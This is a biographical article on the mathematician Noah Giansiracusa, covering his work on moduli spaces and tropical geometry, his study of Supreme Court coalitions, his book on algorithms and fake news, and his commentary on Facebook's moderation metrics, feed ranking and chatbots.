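# Noah Giansiracusa: from algebraic geometry to writing on algorithms and society

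## Training and research in algebraic geometry

Noah Giansiracusa is an American mathematician at Bentley University, a business school near Boston, who writes and speaks mainly for the public about algorithms, misinformation and artificial intelligence (AI). He trained in algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes formed by the solutions of polynomial equations. Readers and broadcasters turn to him about AI because he explains in ordinary language how data-driven algorithms work. These algorithms use collected data to score, rank, predict or select, as a search engine or a credit score does.

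### Education and posts

Giansiracusa earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Washington. In an interview with Higher Education Digest, he named two mentors from college, the physicist Gerald Seidler and the mathematician Jim Morrow, to whom he later dedicated a book. He then earned a doctorate in algebraic geometry at Brown University, in 2011 according to his Bentley University profile. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Dan Abramovich as his first adviser and William Daniel Gillam as his second. Gillam also became a co-author, and Giansiracusa adapted ideas from their joint work for the main theorem of his early research.

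Giansiracusa submitted *Conformal blocks and rational normal curves* (2013) from Brown in January 2011, and by the time the *Journal of Algebraic Geometry* published it in June 2013 he was at the University of California, Berkeley. He gave the University of Georgia as his address on *Factorization of point configurations, cyclic covers, and conformal blocks* (2015), written with Michele Bolognesi. He was an assistant professor at Swarthmore College when he won a federal research grant that began in 2018. He then moved to Bentley and shifted towards data science. He credits his colleague Angela Gibney, who had suggested the project behind the 2013 paper, as another mentor during his postdoctoral and early tenure-track years.

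### Six points on a conic

Most of the early papers concern moduli spaces, in which each point represents one geometric object. For example, a circle in the plane is determined by three numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius, so each circle corresponds to a point in a three-dimensional space, and moving through that space changes the circle.

Giansiracusa worked on $M_{0,n}$, the moduli space of n distinct, labelled points on a line. Two arrangements count as the same if a projective change of coordinates, x ↦ (ax + b)/(cx + d), carries one to the other. Such a change has three free parameters, since only the ratios of a, b, c and d matter, and that is enough to send any three of the points to 0, 1 and infinity. The positions of the remaining n − 3 points distinguish one arrangement from another, so the space has dimension n − 3.

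A rational normal curve is a copy of the line bent into a space of higher dimension. In the plane it is a conic, such as the parabola of points (t, t²). In three dimensions it is the twisted cubic (t, t², t³), and in d dimensions the coordinates continue up to the d-th power of t. Five general points in the plane determine one conic, because the equation of a conic has six coefficients, only their ratios matter, and each point imposes one linear condition on them.

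Six points in the plane have two coordinates each, or 12 numbers in total. A projective change of coordinates in the plane is a 3-by-3 matrix up to scale, so it has 8 free parameters, and the arrangements of six points form a family of dimension 12 − 8 = 4. Five of the points fix a conic. Requiring the sixth to lie on it reduces the dimension to 3, which is also the dimension of the space of six points on a line, 6 − 3.

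The two agree because the conic is itself a copy of the line, with t as its coordinate. Six points on a conic therefore correspond to six values of t, and every projective change of t extends to a projective change of the whole plane. The same holds for any n and for every d up to n − 3. When d = n − 3, the condition no longer restricts general points. For example, any six general points in three-dimensional space already lie on a twisted cubic, and their arrangements have 18 − 15 = 3 dimensions.

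### Adding the limits

$M_{0,n}$ has gaps because two points can move towards each other, and the arrangement they approach no longer consists of distinct points, so it is not in the space. Geometers can fill these gaps in many ways by adding limits, a process called compactification. In the standard compactification, $\overline{M}_{0,n}$, points that are about to collide move onto a new line, which meets the old one at a single point called a node.

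Geometric invariant theory (GIT), a general method for dividing a space by its symmetries, gives other compactifications. It lets points coincide, within limits set by a weight assigned to each point. Bolognesi and Giansiracusa state the rule for points in d-dimensional space. The weights are scaled to add up to d + 1, and an arrangement is allowed if the total weight of the points at any single position, or on any line, plane or larger flat subspace, is at most the dimension of that subspace plus one. For six equally weighted points in the plane, each point weighs one half, so at most two can coincide and at most four can lie on a line. Different weights allow different collisions and so can give different spaces.

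Mikhail Kapranov had found a construction for points on a line, the Chow quotient, that needs no choice of weights. It treats an arrangement and everything that projective changes can turn it into as one geometric object, then adds the limits of such objects. Kapranov proved that the result is $\overline{M}_{0,n}$. In the first version of *Conformal blocks and rational normal curves*, Giansiracusa (2010) proved the same for points on rational normal curves in every dimension d up to n − 3. The points may collide, and the curve may also break. It follows that $\overline{M}_{0,n}$ maps onto all the weighted GIT versions. Others had studied these versions extensively for d = 1, and Giansiracusa and Matthew Simpson had covered conics, but those for d of 3 or more do not seem to have appeared in print before.

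The hard part of the proof is showing that a broken curve has only one limit, however one approaches it. For example, when two lines with three marked points each meet at a node and the target is the plane, so d = 2, the degree can be split between the lines in three ways. If the first line gets degree 2, it becomes a conic and the three points on the other line collapse to a single point of the conic. If each gets degree 1, the result is two straight lines with three points on each. The third case is the first with the lines swapped. Giansiracusa showed that the limit must contain all the pieces that arise in this way, then counted intersections with generic linear subspaces to show that it contains nothing else.

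### Conformal blocks, and the work with Gibney and Bolognesi

The "conformal blocks" in the paper's title come from physics. Conformal field theory yields many vector bundles on $\overline{M}_{0,n}$, called bundles of conformal blocks. In the cases relevant here, each gives a line bundle, which attaches a one-dimensional vector space to every point of the moduli space and can supply the coordinates for a map to another space. Najmuddin Fakhruddin had shown that some of these bundles produce Kapranov's maps for points on a line. Giansiracusa proved that when all n points have equal weight, the GIT maps for rational normal curves also come from conformal blocks, since the line bundles on each side agree up to a positive multiple.

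This explained a symmetry in the physics, where the bundle with label k equals the one with label n − k. In the geometry, the symmetry corresponds to the Gale transform, a duality between n points in d dimensions and n points in n − d − 2 dimensions. If the original points are the columns of a matrix with d + 1 rows, the linear relations among those columns give the n − d − 1 rows of a second matrix, whose columns are the dual points. Valery Goppa had proved, for use in error-correcting codes, that the transform sends distinct points on a rational normal curve to points on another such curve. Giansiracusa extended this to broken curves and colliding points. The transform sends six points in the plane to six points in the plane, and if the original points lie on a conic, it gives back the same arrangement.

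Giansiracusa and Gibney (2011) soon removed the equal-weight restriction in *The cone of type A, level one conformal blocks divisors*. They identified the map given by each member of an infinite family of conformal blocks with arbitrary weights. Each map discards the points of weight zero and then applies one of the GIT maps from the earlier paper. Every such GIT map comes from a member of the family.

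This led to a finiteness theorem. Yi Hu and Sean Keel had conjectured that $\overline{M}_{0,n}$ is a "Mori dream space", which would imply that it has only finitely many maps of a certain basic kind to other spaces. Fakhruddin's bundles seemed as if they might contradict this, because there are infinitely many of them and some lie on the edges of the cone of line bundles that governs such maps. Giansiracusa and Gibney showed that their family produces only finitely many edges. The possible weights form a polytope, which finitely many walls cut into chambers. Within a chamber the line bundle varies linearly with the weights, so an edge can come only from a corner of a chamber, and there are finitely many corners. Giansiracusa and Gibney called finding the corners explicitly quite difficult. Ana-Maria Castravet and Jenia Tevelev later showed that the Hu–Keel conjecture fails for large n, but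 the theorem about this family still holds.

The paper with Bolognesi, first released in 2012, added a third construction. Given points x₁, …, xₙ on a line, the equation yʳ = (x − x₁)^c₁ ⋯ (x − xₙ)^cₙ defines a curve that covers the line with r sheets, which come together at those points. These curves also carry line bundles. Earlier work by Maksym Fedorchuk, and by Giansiracusa and Gibney, had computed degree formulas separately for all three sources (conformal blocks, GIT and coverings) and shown that the line bundles are the same because the formulas match. Bolognesi and Giansiracusa wanted to explain why the formulas match.

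They found a common explanation by looking at what happens when the line breaks in two. Each kind of bundle then splits into a product of two bundles of the same kind, one for each half, and the weights follow the same rule in all three cases. So if the three bundles agree for four points, they agree for any number. For six points of weight 1 with r = 2, the covering is a curve of genus 2 and the GIT construction uses six points on a plane conic. If the line breaks with three points on each side, each half gains a fourth point of weight 1 where it met the other half. That leaves two four-point problems, in which all three bundles have degree 1. The argument explains an old identification of bundles, and I find no new one here.

 

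With David Jensen and Han-Bom Moon, he also built a wider family of compactifications by giving a weight to the curve as well as to the points. In *GIT Compactifications of $M_{0,n}$ and Flips*, Giansiracusa, Jensen and Moon (2011) recovered the standard compactification and many other known ones in this way, and described how the space changes as the weights cross a wall. Some crossings are flips, which cut out one small piece of a space and glue in another. The three authors knew of no earlier flips between spaces of this type. In *Veronese Quotient Models of M0,n and Conformal Blocks*, Gibney, Jensen and colleagues (2013) later studied how these quotients relate to conformal blocks.

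### Tropical geometry and matroids

Giansiracusa's most influential later work is in tropical geometry, which replaces curved shapes with ones made of flat pieces. It does this by redefining arithmetic so that the "sum" of two numbers is the larger of them and their "product" is their ordinary sum. For example, 2 "plus" 3 is 3, and 2 "times" 3 is 5. A polynomial then becomes a function like max(x, y, 0), whose graph is flat except along creases. These creases, where at least two terms tie for the maximum, correspond to the solutions in ordinary algebra. For max(x, y, 0), they are three rays from the origin, which form the tropical version of a line.

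Before 2013 the standard procedure gave a tropical variety only as a set of points, which loses information. For example, x = 0 and x² = 0 have the same solution, but it counts twice in the second equation. *Equations of tropical varieties* (2013), by Jeffrey and Noah Giansiracusa, supplied actual equations. Their "bend relations" set a tropical polynomial equal to each polynomial formed by deleting one of its terms. For the tropical line, this means that max(x, y, 0) must equal max(y, 0), max(x, 0) and max(x, y). At the point (1, 1) all four are 1, so the point is a solution. At (2, 1) deleting x lowers the maximum from 2 to 1, so that point is not a solution.

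The equations recover the older set of points and contain more information. For a shape that a single equation defines in projective space, they determine the multiplicities, the whole numbers attached to the flat pieces. They also preserve the Hilbert polynomial, which encodes a shape's dimension and degree. Andrew MacPherson had found the same equations independently in his thesis, as the two authors acknowledge. The paper appeared in the *Duke Mathematical Journal*. The survey *$\mathbb{F}_1$ for everyone* (2018) describes the approach as "paradigm changing", and *Tropical geometry over the tropical hyperfield* (2019) refines the construction under the name "Giansiracusa bend".

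Part of the tropical work rests on matroids. The matroid of a matrix, or table of numbers, is the pattern of which columns depend on which others. Matroids in general are defined by the rules that such patterns obey, so they also include patterns that no actual matrix produces. In Swarthmore College's *NSF Grant Allows Mathematician Noah Giansiracusa to Study the Poetry of Pure Math*, Giansiracusa compared this to imaginary numbers. The National Science Foundation gave him $165,000 from September 2018 to August 2021 to apply geometric methods to matroids. He also wrote *A module-theoretic approach to matroids* with Colin Crowley and Joshua Mundinger. His one recorded doctoral student, Xian Wu, graduated from Georgia in 2019, after Giansiracusa had left for Swarthmore.

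Giansiracusa told the college that pure mathematicians follow aesthetics more than utility, and he likened each piece of their work to a poem. But the same grant also paid for a four-day summer programme on mathematics and law for students from nearby Chester High School, which he ran with an undergraduate, Cameron Ricciardi. The two had surveyed the uses of geometry in law, including redistricting, and had applied plane geometry to voting patterns on the US Supreme Court. Giansiracusa called applying mathematics to an outside field "quite a new experience". He wanted the students to see that anyone can help in using mathematics and in "preventing the misuse of it".

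## From data science teaching to a book on fake news

The Supreme Court project was part of Giansiracusa's wider move towards data. He told Higher Education Digest that he moved in that direction after noticing in the late 2010s that many of his students were majoring in mathematics because they wanted to do data science. He then found research less absorbing than helping students understand the data-driven algorithms they met in daily life. He loved the "sleuthing aspect" of figuring out how systems worked when their owners would say little about them.

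In an earlier interview, R Views' *A Mathematician's Perspective on Topological Data Analysis and R* (2018), he gave more personal reasons for the change, which was then still under way. He recalled doubting, as a postdoctoral researcher, whether proving abstract theorems was the best use of his effort. He stayed in algebraic geometry because he would soon be looking for a tenure-track job and expected a college to hire him only for a subject he had published in. This account is compatible with the later one, but it suggests that he wanted more practical work some years before his students gave him a reason to teach it.

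### Topological data analysis and the Supreme Court

He came to data science through topological data analysis, which measures the shape of a cloud of data points. Its best-known technique is persistent homology, in which a program links points that lie within a chosen distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters, loops and cavities appear and vanish. The features that last longest are the most likely to be real.

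Giansiracusa told R Views that this appealed to pure mathematicians because they felt left out of the "data revolution" and could join one branch of it by adding "one more chapter" to what they already knew. "And so we hoped, and we hyped," he said. He began with an undergraduate reading course, then taught a class in which students downloaded data sets and experimented with them. He also co-wrote a paper on a new way to display the results of persistent homology and worked on *Persistent homology machine learning for fingerprint classification* (2017).

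By the time of the interview, Giansiracusa made only modest claims for topological data analysis. The interviewer quoted the statistician Larry Wasserman, who thought it had so far had little impact on data analysis. Giansiracusa replied that it did not need to beat other methods, only to be useful alongside them. He said its simplest output holds essentially the same information as hierarchical clustering, a standard way of grouping data, and he suggested dropping the name "topological data analysis".

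The legal research used simpler geometry. Giansiracusa and Ricciardi (2018), in *Spatial analysis of U.S. Supreme Court 5-to-4 decisions*, asked why so many narrow rulings do not follow the usual split between liberal and conservative justices. Nine justices can form 126 groups of five. Between 2009 and 2015, 16 of those groups formed the majority in a 5-to-4 decision, and only two of the 16 were the expected liberal and conservative blocs.

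They first measured how often each pair of justices voted on the same side. They then used multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, to turn these rates into a map on which justices who often agreed appear close together. Finally, they applied two tests to each group of five justices. A group passes the first test if some point on the map has exactly those five as its nearest justices. It passes the second if a straight line can separate the five from the other four.

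The nearest-point test picked out 20 groups for 2009–2015, eight of which had formed a majority. Twenty groups chosen at random would on average include two or three that had. The line test picked out ten groups, five of which had formed a majority. Both tests found the strangest majority of the period, in a 2015 Maryland tax case, where Alito, Breyer, Kennedy, Roberts and Sotomayor voted together. For the court of 1994–2004, the line test picked out 11 groups, all of which had formed majorities, but it missed 27 others.

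These are good results for such simple rules, but the map is built from the same votes the rules are tested on, so the method describes past coalitions and has not predicted new ones. Neither test accounts for the paper's opening example, the 2012 ruling in which Chief Justice Roberts joined four liberals to uphold the Affordable Care Act. Giansiracusa and Ricciardi handle it with a separate measure of distance, which identifies Roberts as the member of the majority most likely to have defected. In a companion paper, *Computational geometry and the U.S. Supreme Court* (2018), they added models in which a vote's outcome has a strength as well as a location. A biography at Tech Policy Press lists phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, among Giansiracusa's other research interests.

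### The seminar and the post at Bentley

In spring 2020 Giansiracusa was teaching a first-year seminar on data and society when the pandemic lockdowns began. The college sent the students home, and the class continued online. He told Higher Education Digest that everyone had questions about what they were seeing on the internet and which news to trust, so he turned the course towards the role of algorithms in spreading information. Several students said they were passing on what they learned to parents and siblings. That persuaded him the material could reach a much larger audience, and he wrote a book.

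The college was almost certainly Bentley, though he did not name it in the interview. The author's note in *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News* (Giansiracusa, 2021) describes him as an assistant professor at Bentley who had "most recently" created a seminar on truth and lies in data and algorithms. In the acknowledgements, he thanks several people at Bentley for believing in him as a data scientist and for the opportunities that led to the book.

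His Bentley University profile doesn't say when he was appointed or promoted, but other documents narrow down both dates. He was still at Swarthmore in April 2018, the date of the Supreme Court paper, and if Bentley hosted the seminar, he had moved by early 2020. He was still an assistant professor in November 2022, when he published an article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He had become an associate professor by the time of the Higher Education Digest interview, which mentions his 2026 award, and biographies that call him an assistant professor predate the promotion.

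### A book about both sides

Apress published the book in July 2021. Giansiracusa uses "fake news" for misinformation of every kind, including deliberate lies, and he assumes no knowledge of mathematics or computing. The title has two verbs because he thinks algorithms help people produce, fund and spread false stories, while similar techniques help others find those stories and limit their reach.

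The nine chapters focus more on the damage. Giansiracusa begins with the economics of online journalism, then covers machine-written articles, deepfakes and YouTube. In a chapter on automated lie detection, then being tested at airports, he considers whether AI can help. He then turns to Google's search results, the advertising business of Google and Facebook, and the spread of stories on social media, and ends with fact-checking tools that readers can use themselves. He draws mainly on other people's investigations and thanks a long list of technology journalists for the work on which the book "relies so heavily".

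The opening chapter examines the financial incentives behind blogs and online news. Most blogs and free news sites earn money when readers see or click on advertisements, so they need traffic. In the mid-2000s, many bloggers received a flat five or ten dollars per post. Gawker, a popular blog, switched to a monthly salary with a bonus for pageviews, and hung a large board in its office showing every writer's running total. Others soon did the same. A pageview counts as soon as someone clicks, even if that person never reads the article, so a false story with a good headline earns as much as a true one. Checking facts takes time that a writer could spend on another post, and readers who return to complain about an error also add pageviews.

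False stories can also spread from small sites to large ones. A specialist or local blog publishes a rumour without checking it. A bigger blog, short of material, then reports that the small blog has published the rumour, which is accurate even if the rumour is false. Once enough sites have repeated the story, a national newspaper can cover the attention it is getting as news.

Giansiracusa gives examples of people who had told reporters how they made money from fake news. Paris Wade and Ben Goldman, two unemployed restaurant workers, ran a site that drew tens of millions of pageviews in six months of 2016 and made up to $40,000 a month. About 95% of its traffic came from Facebook. Jestin Coler invented a newspaper, the *Denver Guardian*, whose only news story was about the death of an FBI agent who had supposedly leaked Hillary Clinton's emails. Facebook users shared the story more than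 half a million times, and Coler's company was bringing him about $20,000 a month.

These cases show that lying could be profitable, but Giansiracusa holds the pageview "most responsible" for the poor state of online journalism. Some of his own examples suggest other motives. Coler said he first set out to expose the gullibility of the far right, and only later saw how much money he could make. The book also describes a network of more than a thousand imitation local news sites, where the *New York Times* found that political operatives, think tanks and companies were ordering articles. Advertising income explains little about these sites, because clients pay for the opinions they publish.

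Giansiracusa's preferred remedy is the subscription, which gives publishers a reason to keep their readers' trust, because disappointed readers can cancel. He credits subscriptions with ending the sensational "yellow press" of the 1890s. But he admits that paywalls leave poorer readers with the free sites, and that few people will pay for more than one or two newspapers, which favours the largest papers.

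### Choosing what people see

The YouTube chapter is about the algorithm that recommends each viewer's next video. *The Mathematics of Misinformation*, Mastantuono's Bentley article about the book, cites its main figures, which are that people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day and that the algorithm was responsible for 70% of that time. The algorithm was designed to keep people watching, so someone who finished a conspiracy video would be shown others like it, often from different creators. Giansiracusa argues that this apparent agreement made even an implausible theory feel confirmed. The 70% figure shows how much power the algorithm had, but not how many of its choices were extreme or how many viewers would have found such videos anyway.

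Better evidence on this point came from Facebook a few months after the book. In autumn 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released a large collection of the company's internal documents. Giansiracusa (2022), in *The Mathematics of Misinformation*, the *Notices* article, which happens to share its title with Bentley's, used them to explain how Facebook ranked posts. For each post that a user might see, the company estimated the probability $q_i$ of each possible response, such as a like, a comment or an angry reaction. It multiplied each probability by a weight $w_i$ and added the results to get the post's value:

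$$v = \sum_i w_i q_i$$

The posts with the highest values went to the top. Likely breaches of Facebook's rules had a negative weight, and an angry reaction originally counted five times as much as a like.

Suppose that a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 4% chance of liking a political rumour and a 3% chance of reacting angrily to the rumour. If a like has a weight of 1, an angry reaction has a weight of 5 and nothing else counts, the photo scores 0.10 and the rumour scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.19, so the rumour ranks first. Facebook eventually cut the weight of anger to zero, because angry reactions tended to appear on divisive posts and misinformation. With that change, the rumour's score falls to 0.04 and the photo ranks first.

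The leaked research also covered another change, which was to demote a post according to how many times people had passed it on in a chain, from one friend to the next. Facebook's researchers estimated that doing so strongly would reduce misinformation on civic subjects by about 25% for links and 50% for photos. This tests the book's argument more directly than the YouTube figures do, because it measures the effect of changing only the algorithm, not the users.

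### Machine-written text and deepfakes

The book appeared a year after the release of GPT-3, an OpenAI program that learned to write by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. It could generate 10,000 words for about a penny, and many people feared that it would flood the internet with false articles. In November 2022 Giansiracusa reported that this had not happened. He suggested that fake news was already cheap to write by hand, and that the hard part was writing something people would share, which still seemed to require human involvement.

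He also tried GPT-3 himself, giving it a headline about a mathematician solving a famous "millennium problem". It produced a report that Andrew Wiles had found a new proof of the ABC conjecture, which was plausible enough that Giansiracusa searched Google to check whether he had missed the news. The ABC conjecture is not one of the millennium problems, and the article contradicted itself by saying that the conjecture was proposed in the 19th century and had then resisted proof for 500 years. He had picked this version from several, many of them less convincing. His judgment that the flood had not come covers only the period before chatbots, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that same month.

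He explained how one common deepfake method puts person A's face into a film of person B. A small colour image of a face, 100 pixels square, consists of 30,000 numbers. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress these to perhaps 50 and to rebuild the image from them. The forger trains one autoencoder on pictures of A and another on pictures of B, but makes the two share the half that compresses. The 50 numbers then record features such as the angle of the head or the width of a smile in the same way for both people. If the forger compresses a frame of B and rebuilds it with the rebuilding half trained on A, A's face appears with B's expression.

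Deepfakes, the subject of one chapter, were soon used in the war in Ukraine. In March 2022, a month after Russia's invasion, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. It was crude, Zelensky denied it almost at once, and it fooled few people. Bentley University lists later CNN interviews with Giansiracusa about a political consultant charged over a fake telephone message from Joe Biden, and about technology companies' promises to crack down on deepfakes.

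### Software against falsehood

The "prevent" half of the book's title has proved harder to support. One way to detect machine-written text is to use a similar program to measure how predictable each word is, since people choose unlikely words more often than machines do. Giansiracusa found that this works reasonably well when the detecting program closely resembles the one that wrote the text, but he considered it impractical with many different programs in use.

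Other researchers have tried to recognise false stories by the way they spread. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied more than 100,000 stories on Twitter and found that people were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones, even after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them. But they included only stories that fact-checkers had examined, and Giansiracusa notes that fact-checkers seldom check obviously true reports. He thinks that software that relies only on patterns of spread will always flag too many true stories, because the patterns vary so much between subjects, places and platforms. He thinks the patterns are more useful for deciding which suspicious posts human moderators should look at first.

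Software has done better at finding fake accounts. Facebook built a system that examines more than 20,000 features of a user and their friends, and used it to remove over five billion accounts in 2020. That September, Facebook and Twitter exposed a group of Russian accounts with computer-generated profile photos. The accounts were detected through the pattern of their connections rather than their photos.

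Google's experience supports his view that people have to stay involved. Days after the 2016 election, its top result for "final election results" was a blog that wrongly said Donald Trump had won the popular vote. Google's original formula, PageRank, ranks each page by the share of time someone would spend there if they wandered the web, usually following links and sometimes jumping to a random page. Propagandists could exploit this by building networks of sites that linked to each other. Google has since paid thousands of contract workers to rate search results by hand, and it trains its algorithms on their ratings. Giansiracusa credits the company with "tremendous strides" but doesn't say it has solved the problem.

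Since then, software has begun to write corrections as well as look for errors. In October 2026 Renée DiResta, a researcher whom Giansiracusa quotes in the book's first chapter, described an AI bot she had built to check claims about the US midterm elections. She also found that six AI writers, all run by X (formerly Twitter), dominated Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections to posts. The book's last chapter, by contrast, offers readers tools for checking what they read.

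### Reception

The economist Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the World Bank, endorsed the book. In O'Reilly's description, he says there is "no better guide to the strategies and stakes of this battle" and that it is a joy to read a mathematician who can write.

Bill Wood (2022), a mathematician at the University of Northern Iowa, gave a more independent opinion in a review for the Mathematical Association of America. He found the book "precise and thorough, yet brisk", recommended it for courses on data and society, and liked how it connected new problems with old ones, such as deepfakes with doctored photographs. But he thought solutions were "a much taller order" than explanations, and that some of the details might not age well. GPT-3, which is named in the subtitle, has since become dated. Wood also observed that the book has to assume some objective reality,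 and that this alone would bother some readers.

Giansiracusa told Mastantuono that companies would not fix these problems by themselves and that the federal government should make them more open about their algorithms and more accountable for the results. Romer contacted him after reading the book, and the two began working together on ways to restrain the largest technology companies, while Giansiracusa made the same case in newspapers and magazines.

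## Opinion articles and broadcasts on platforms and AI

By the time the book came out in 2021, Giansiracusa was also writing for the general press. An early biography at Tech Policy Press, an online publication to which he contributes, lists the Boston Globe, Wired, Slate and Fast Company among his outlets. Penguin Random House, his later publisher, adds Scientific American, TIME and the Washington Post. Two of his early arguments were about how Facebook measured its success against hate speech and who should decide what its users see.

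### The 97% figure

In autumn 2021 Facebook said that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found more than 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company first published the figure. Giansiracusa explained in Wired that year why this does not mean that the software catches nearly all hate speech.

Facebook's parent company defines the measure in Meta's *Proactive rate*. Meta counts the posts that it found and acted on before anyone reported them, and divides by all the posts it acted on:

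$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{\text{posts Meta found first and acted on}}{\text{all posts Meta acted on}}$$

A hateful post that Meta never acts on appears in neither number.

Suppose users publish 2,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 100. Software found 97 of those first, and users reported the other three. The proactive rate is 97%, yet 1,900 hateful posts are still up, and the software has caught less than 5% of the total. If Facebook had removed 1,000 posts, 970 of them found first by software, the rate would also be 97%, but half of the hateful posts would be gone.

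The rate can even fall when moderation improves. Suppose that in the first case users report more posts, leading Facebook to remove another 100. Only 1,800 remain, but the proactive rate drops to 97 out of 200, or 48.5%. Meta acknowledges that better reporting by users can lower the rate. It is also generous in what it counts as its own discovery. If someone complains about a Facebook page and reviewers then find a hateful post on it, Meta counts the post as its own find unless somebody had reported that particular post.

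The Wall Street Journal used internal documents to estimate what the proactive rate leaves out, the share of rule-breaking posts that Facebook removed. The Journal reported that this was only "a low-single-digit percentage", according to ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*. The 5% in the example is therefore, if anything, too high. Frances Haugen, who had leaked the documents, also wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about Facebook's hate speech moderation. Kissane discusses that letter in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* and argues that platforms can estimate from samples how much of a problem they have, but don't publish the estimates because nobody forces them to.

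Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied to the Journal within days. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech. It stood at 0.05%, or five in every 10,000 views, and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Rosen also thought the company shouldn't be judged by removals alone. Facebook set a high bar for automatic removal because software can mistake a post that describes or condemns abuse for the abuse itself. When the software was less certain, it could show the post to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

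The removal rate and prevalence can both be low. If the 1,900 remaining posts in the example get 50 views each, for 95,000 in total, and posts of all kinds get 190 million views in the same period, prevalence is 0.05%. So Facebook could leave up nearly all hateful posts and still keep most users from seeing them.

But prevalence is an average. At 0.05%, someone who sees 200 posts a day would see a hateful one about every ten days, while a member of a group that attracts abuse might see far more. Prevalence also depends on what Facebook judges to be hate speech, although Rosen promised an audit by the accounting firm EY. Giansiracusa was right about the 97% figure, and Facebook nearly agreed with him, but his argument does not establish whether Facebook's software was reducing the hate speech people saw.

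The misreading continued after Rosen's concession. *Big Tech Hasn't Fixed AI's Misinformation Problem—Yet*, published in TIME in February 2023, objects to a recent claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that the company's filters caught nearly all the hate speech on the platform. Giansiracusa almost certainly wrote the article, since his speakers' bureau lists it among those "featuring" him and the text never mentions him. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still gives the proactive rate alongside prevalence.

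### Choosing a recommendation algorithm

In early 2022 Giansiracusa wrote in the Boston Globe that Facebook should give users more control over the recommendation algorithm that orders their news feeds. That May he explained the idea at length in The Markup's *Shopping for an Algorithm* (2022), an interview with the journalist Julia Angwin. YouTube kept recommending that Angwin's 14-year-old son watch videos in which men attacked immigrants or talked of killing women who rejected them. If she blocked the site, he would also lose the mathematics and chess channels he loved. She wanted a menu of algorithms, perhaps with a "hate-free" option or one run by a channel she trusted.

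Giansiracusa proposed two sets of controls for Facebook. The first was a row of switches that would let users turn off any or all of the personal data Facebook uses to predict how they will respond to a post, such as their searches, past engagement and demographic details. With everything off, Facebook would rank a post by its content and by how other people had responded to it. Turning everything off would change the probabilities $q_i$ in the formula for a post's value, $v = \sum_i w_i q_i$, so that they were no longer predictions tailored to one person.

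The second set of controls would let users change the weights $w_i$, which Facebook chose for everyone. In the earlier example, a friend's holiday photo scored 0.10 and a political rumour scored 0.04 + 0.03w, where w is the weight of an angry reaction. The rumour ranks first whenever w is above 2, so Facebook's original weight of 5 put it first for every user with those probabilities. Under the proposal, someone who dislikes political arguments could set w to 0 and see the photo first, while someone else could leave it at 5. Users could also raise the weight on closeness to see more of their friends and family, and adjust the filters for hate speech and misinformation.

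He described the plan as a compromise, because Facebook would keep ranking posts by predicted engagement. Haugen had called for a chronological feed, which ignores such predictions. Facebook and Twitter already offered one as an option, and the European Union had just adopted the Digital Services Act, which would require large platforms to offer at least one algorithm that does not rely on users' behaviour.

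Angwin asked whether people would find so many settings daunting. Giansiracusa suggested presets like those on a television, with names such as "news junkie" or "friends and family". These would be easier to use, but people who never opened the menu would still get whatever Facebook had chosen, so the default would matter more than any of the alternatives. He also compared algorithms to aeroplanes. He is happy to fly without understanding aeronautics because he trusts the government to regulate aeroplanes and the pilots to know their job. Since passengers do not adjust the controls, the comparison supports inspection and regulation better than it supports his proposal.

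It is also unclear how much the change would improve what people see, and Giansiracusa himself said he did not know what would happen on a global scale. One reason for this uncertainty, given in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, is that many effects people blame on either users or algorithms arise from the two interacting, which researchers lack the access and methods to observe fully. A person might turn down angry posts in the settings and still click on every one that got through. Giansiracusa later described such a loop in an excerpt from his second book. The Berkman Klein Center's *How the Secret Algorithms Behind Social Media Actually Work* (2025) quotes him comparing some posts to junk food: people click, the algorithm serves more, and the posts become harder to resist. Sliders would at least let people record what they want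 when they are not looking at such posts.

Angwin also worried that users would retreat further into separate versions of reality. Giansiracusa replied that social media was fragmenting anyway, as people lost trust in any single large platform. If he and a neighbour with opposite politics stayed on Facebook with different settings, they would still see each other's posts, but with different emphasis. This argument is reasonable for ordinary political taste but weaker for filters on misinformation and hate speech. The users most likely to turn off a misinformation filter may be those who already believe the misinformation, and hate speech largely harms people other than the reader who chose to see it. Platforms would still need to remove the worst posts for everyone, which is the subject of the Wired article.

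Facebook would also have to agree to add the controls. Giansiracusa thought this would be simple because the company was already making the same adjustments behind the scenes, and he hoped that platforms might offer the data switches even if legislators could not agree to require them. That hope is hard to reconcile with his view that technology companies will not fix these problems on their own. His best argument may be the more modest one that a list of switches would show people which data Facebook uses, even if they never used the switches. He still held the general idea in 2026, when he said in Science News Explores' *Understanding algorithms*, written for young readers, that people who know about algorithms "can tailor them".

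### Chatbots

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he turned to the companies racing to build chatbots. In a February 2023 article in TIME, he argued that safety makes commercial sense. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta had released Galactica, a program for summarising and writing scientific papers, but it withdrew the program after three days of criticism. One user had easily produced a convincing medical paper on the benefits of eating broken glass. ChatGPT was believed to be about the same size as OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, but people had scored its answers during training, partly to filter out harmful ones. Its growth broke records. He attributed most of the difference in the two products' success to OpenAI's greater care.

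The comparison can't support so strong a conclusion. Human scoring made ChatGPT more useful as well as less offensive, and Galactica was a specialist tool that few people would have used daily even if it had been safe. The article acknowledges that determined users could easily evade ChatGPT's safeguards, and also calls for government regulation.

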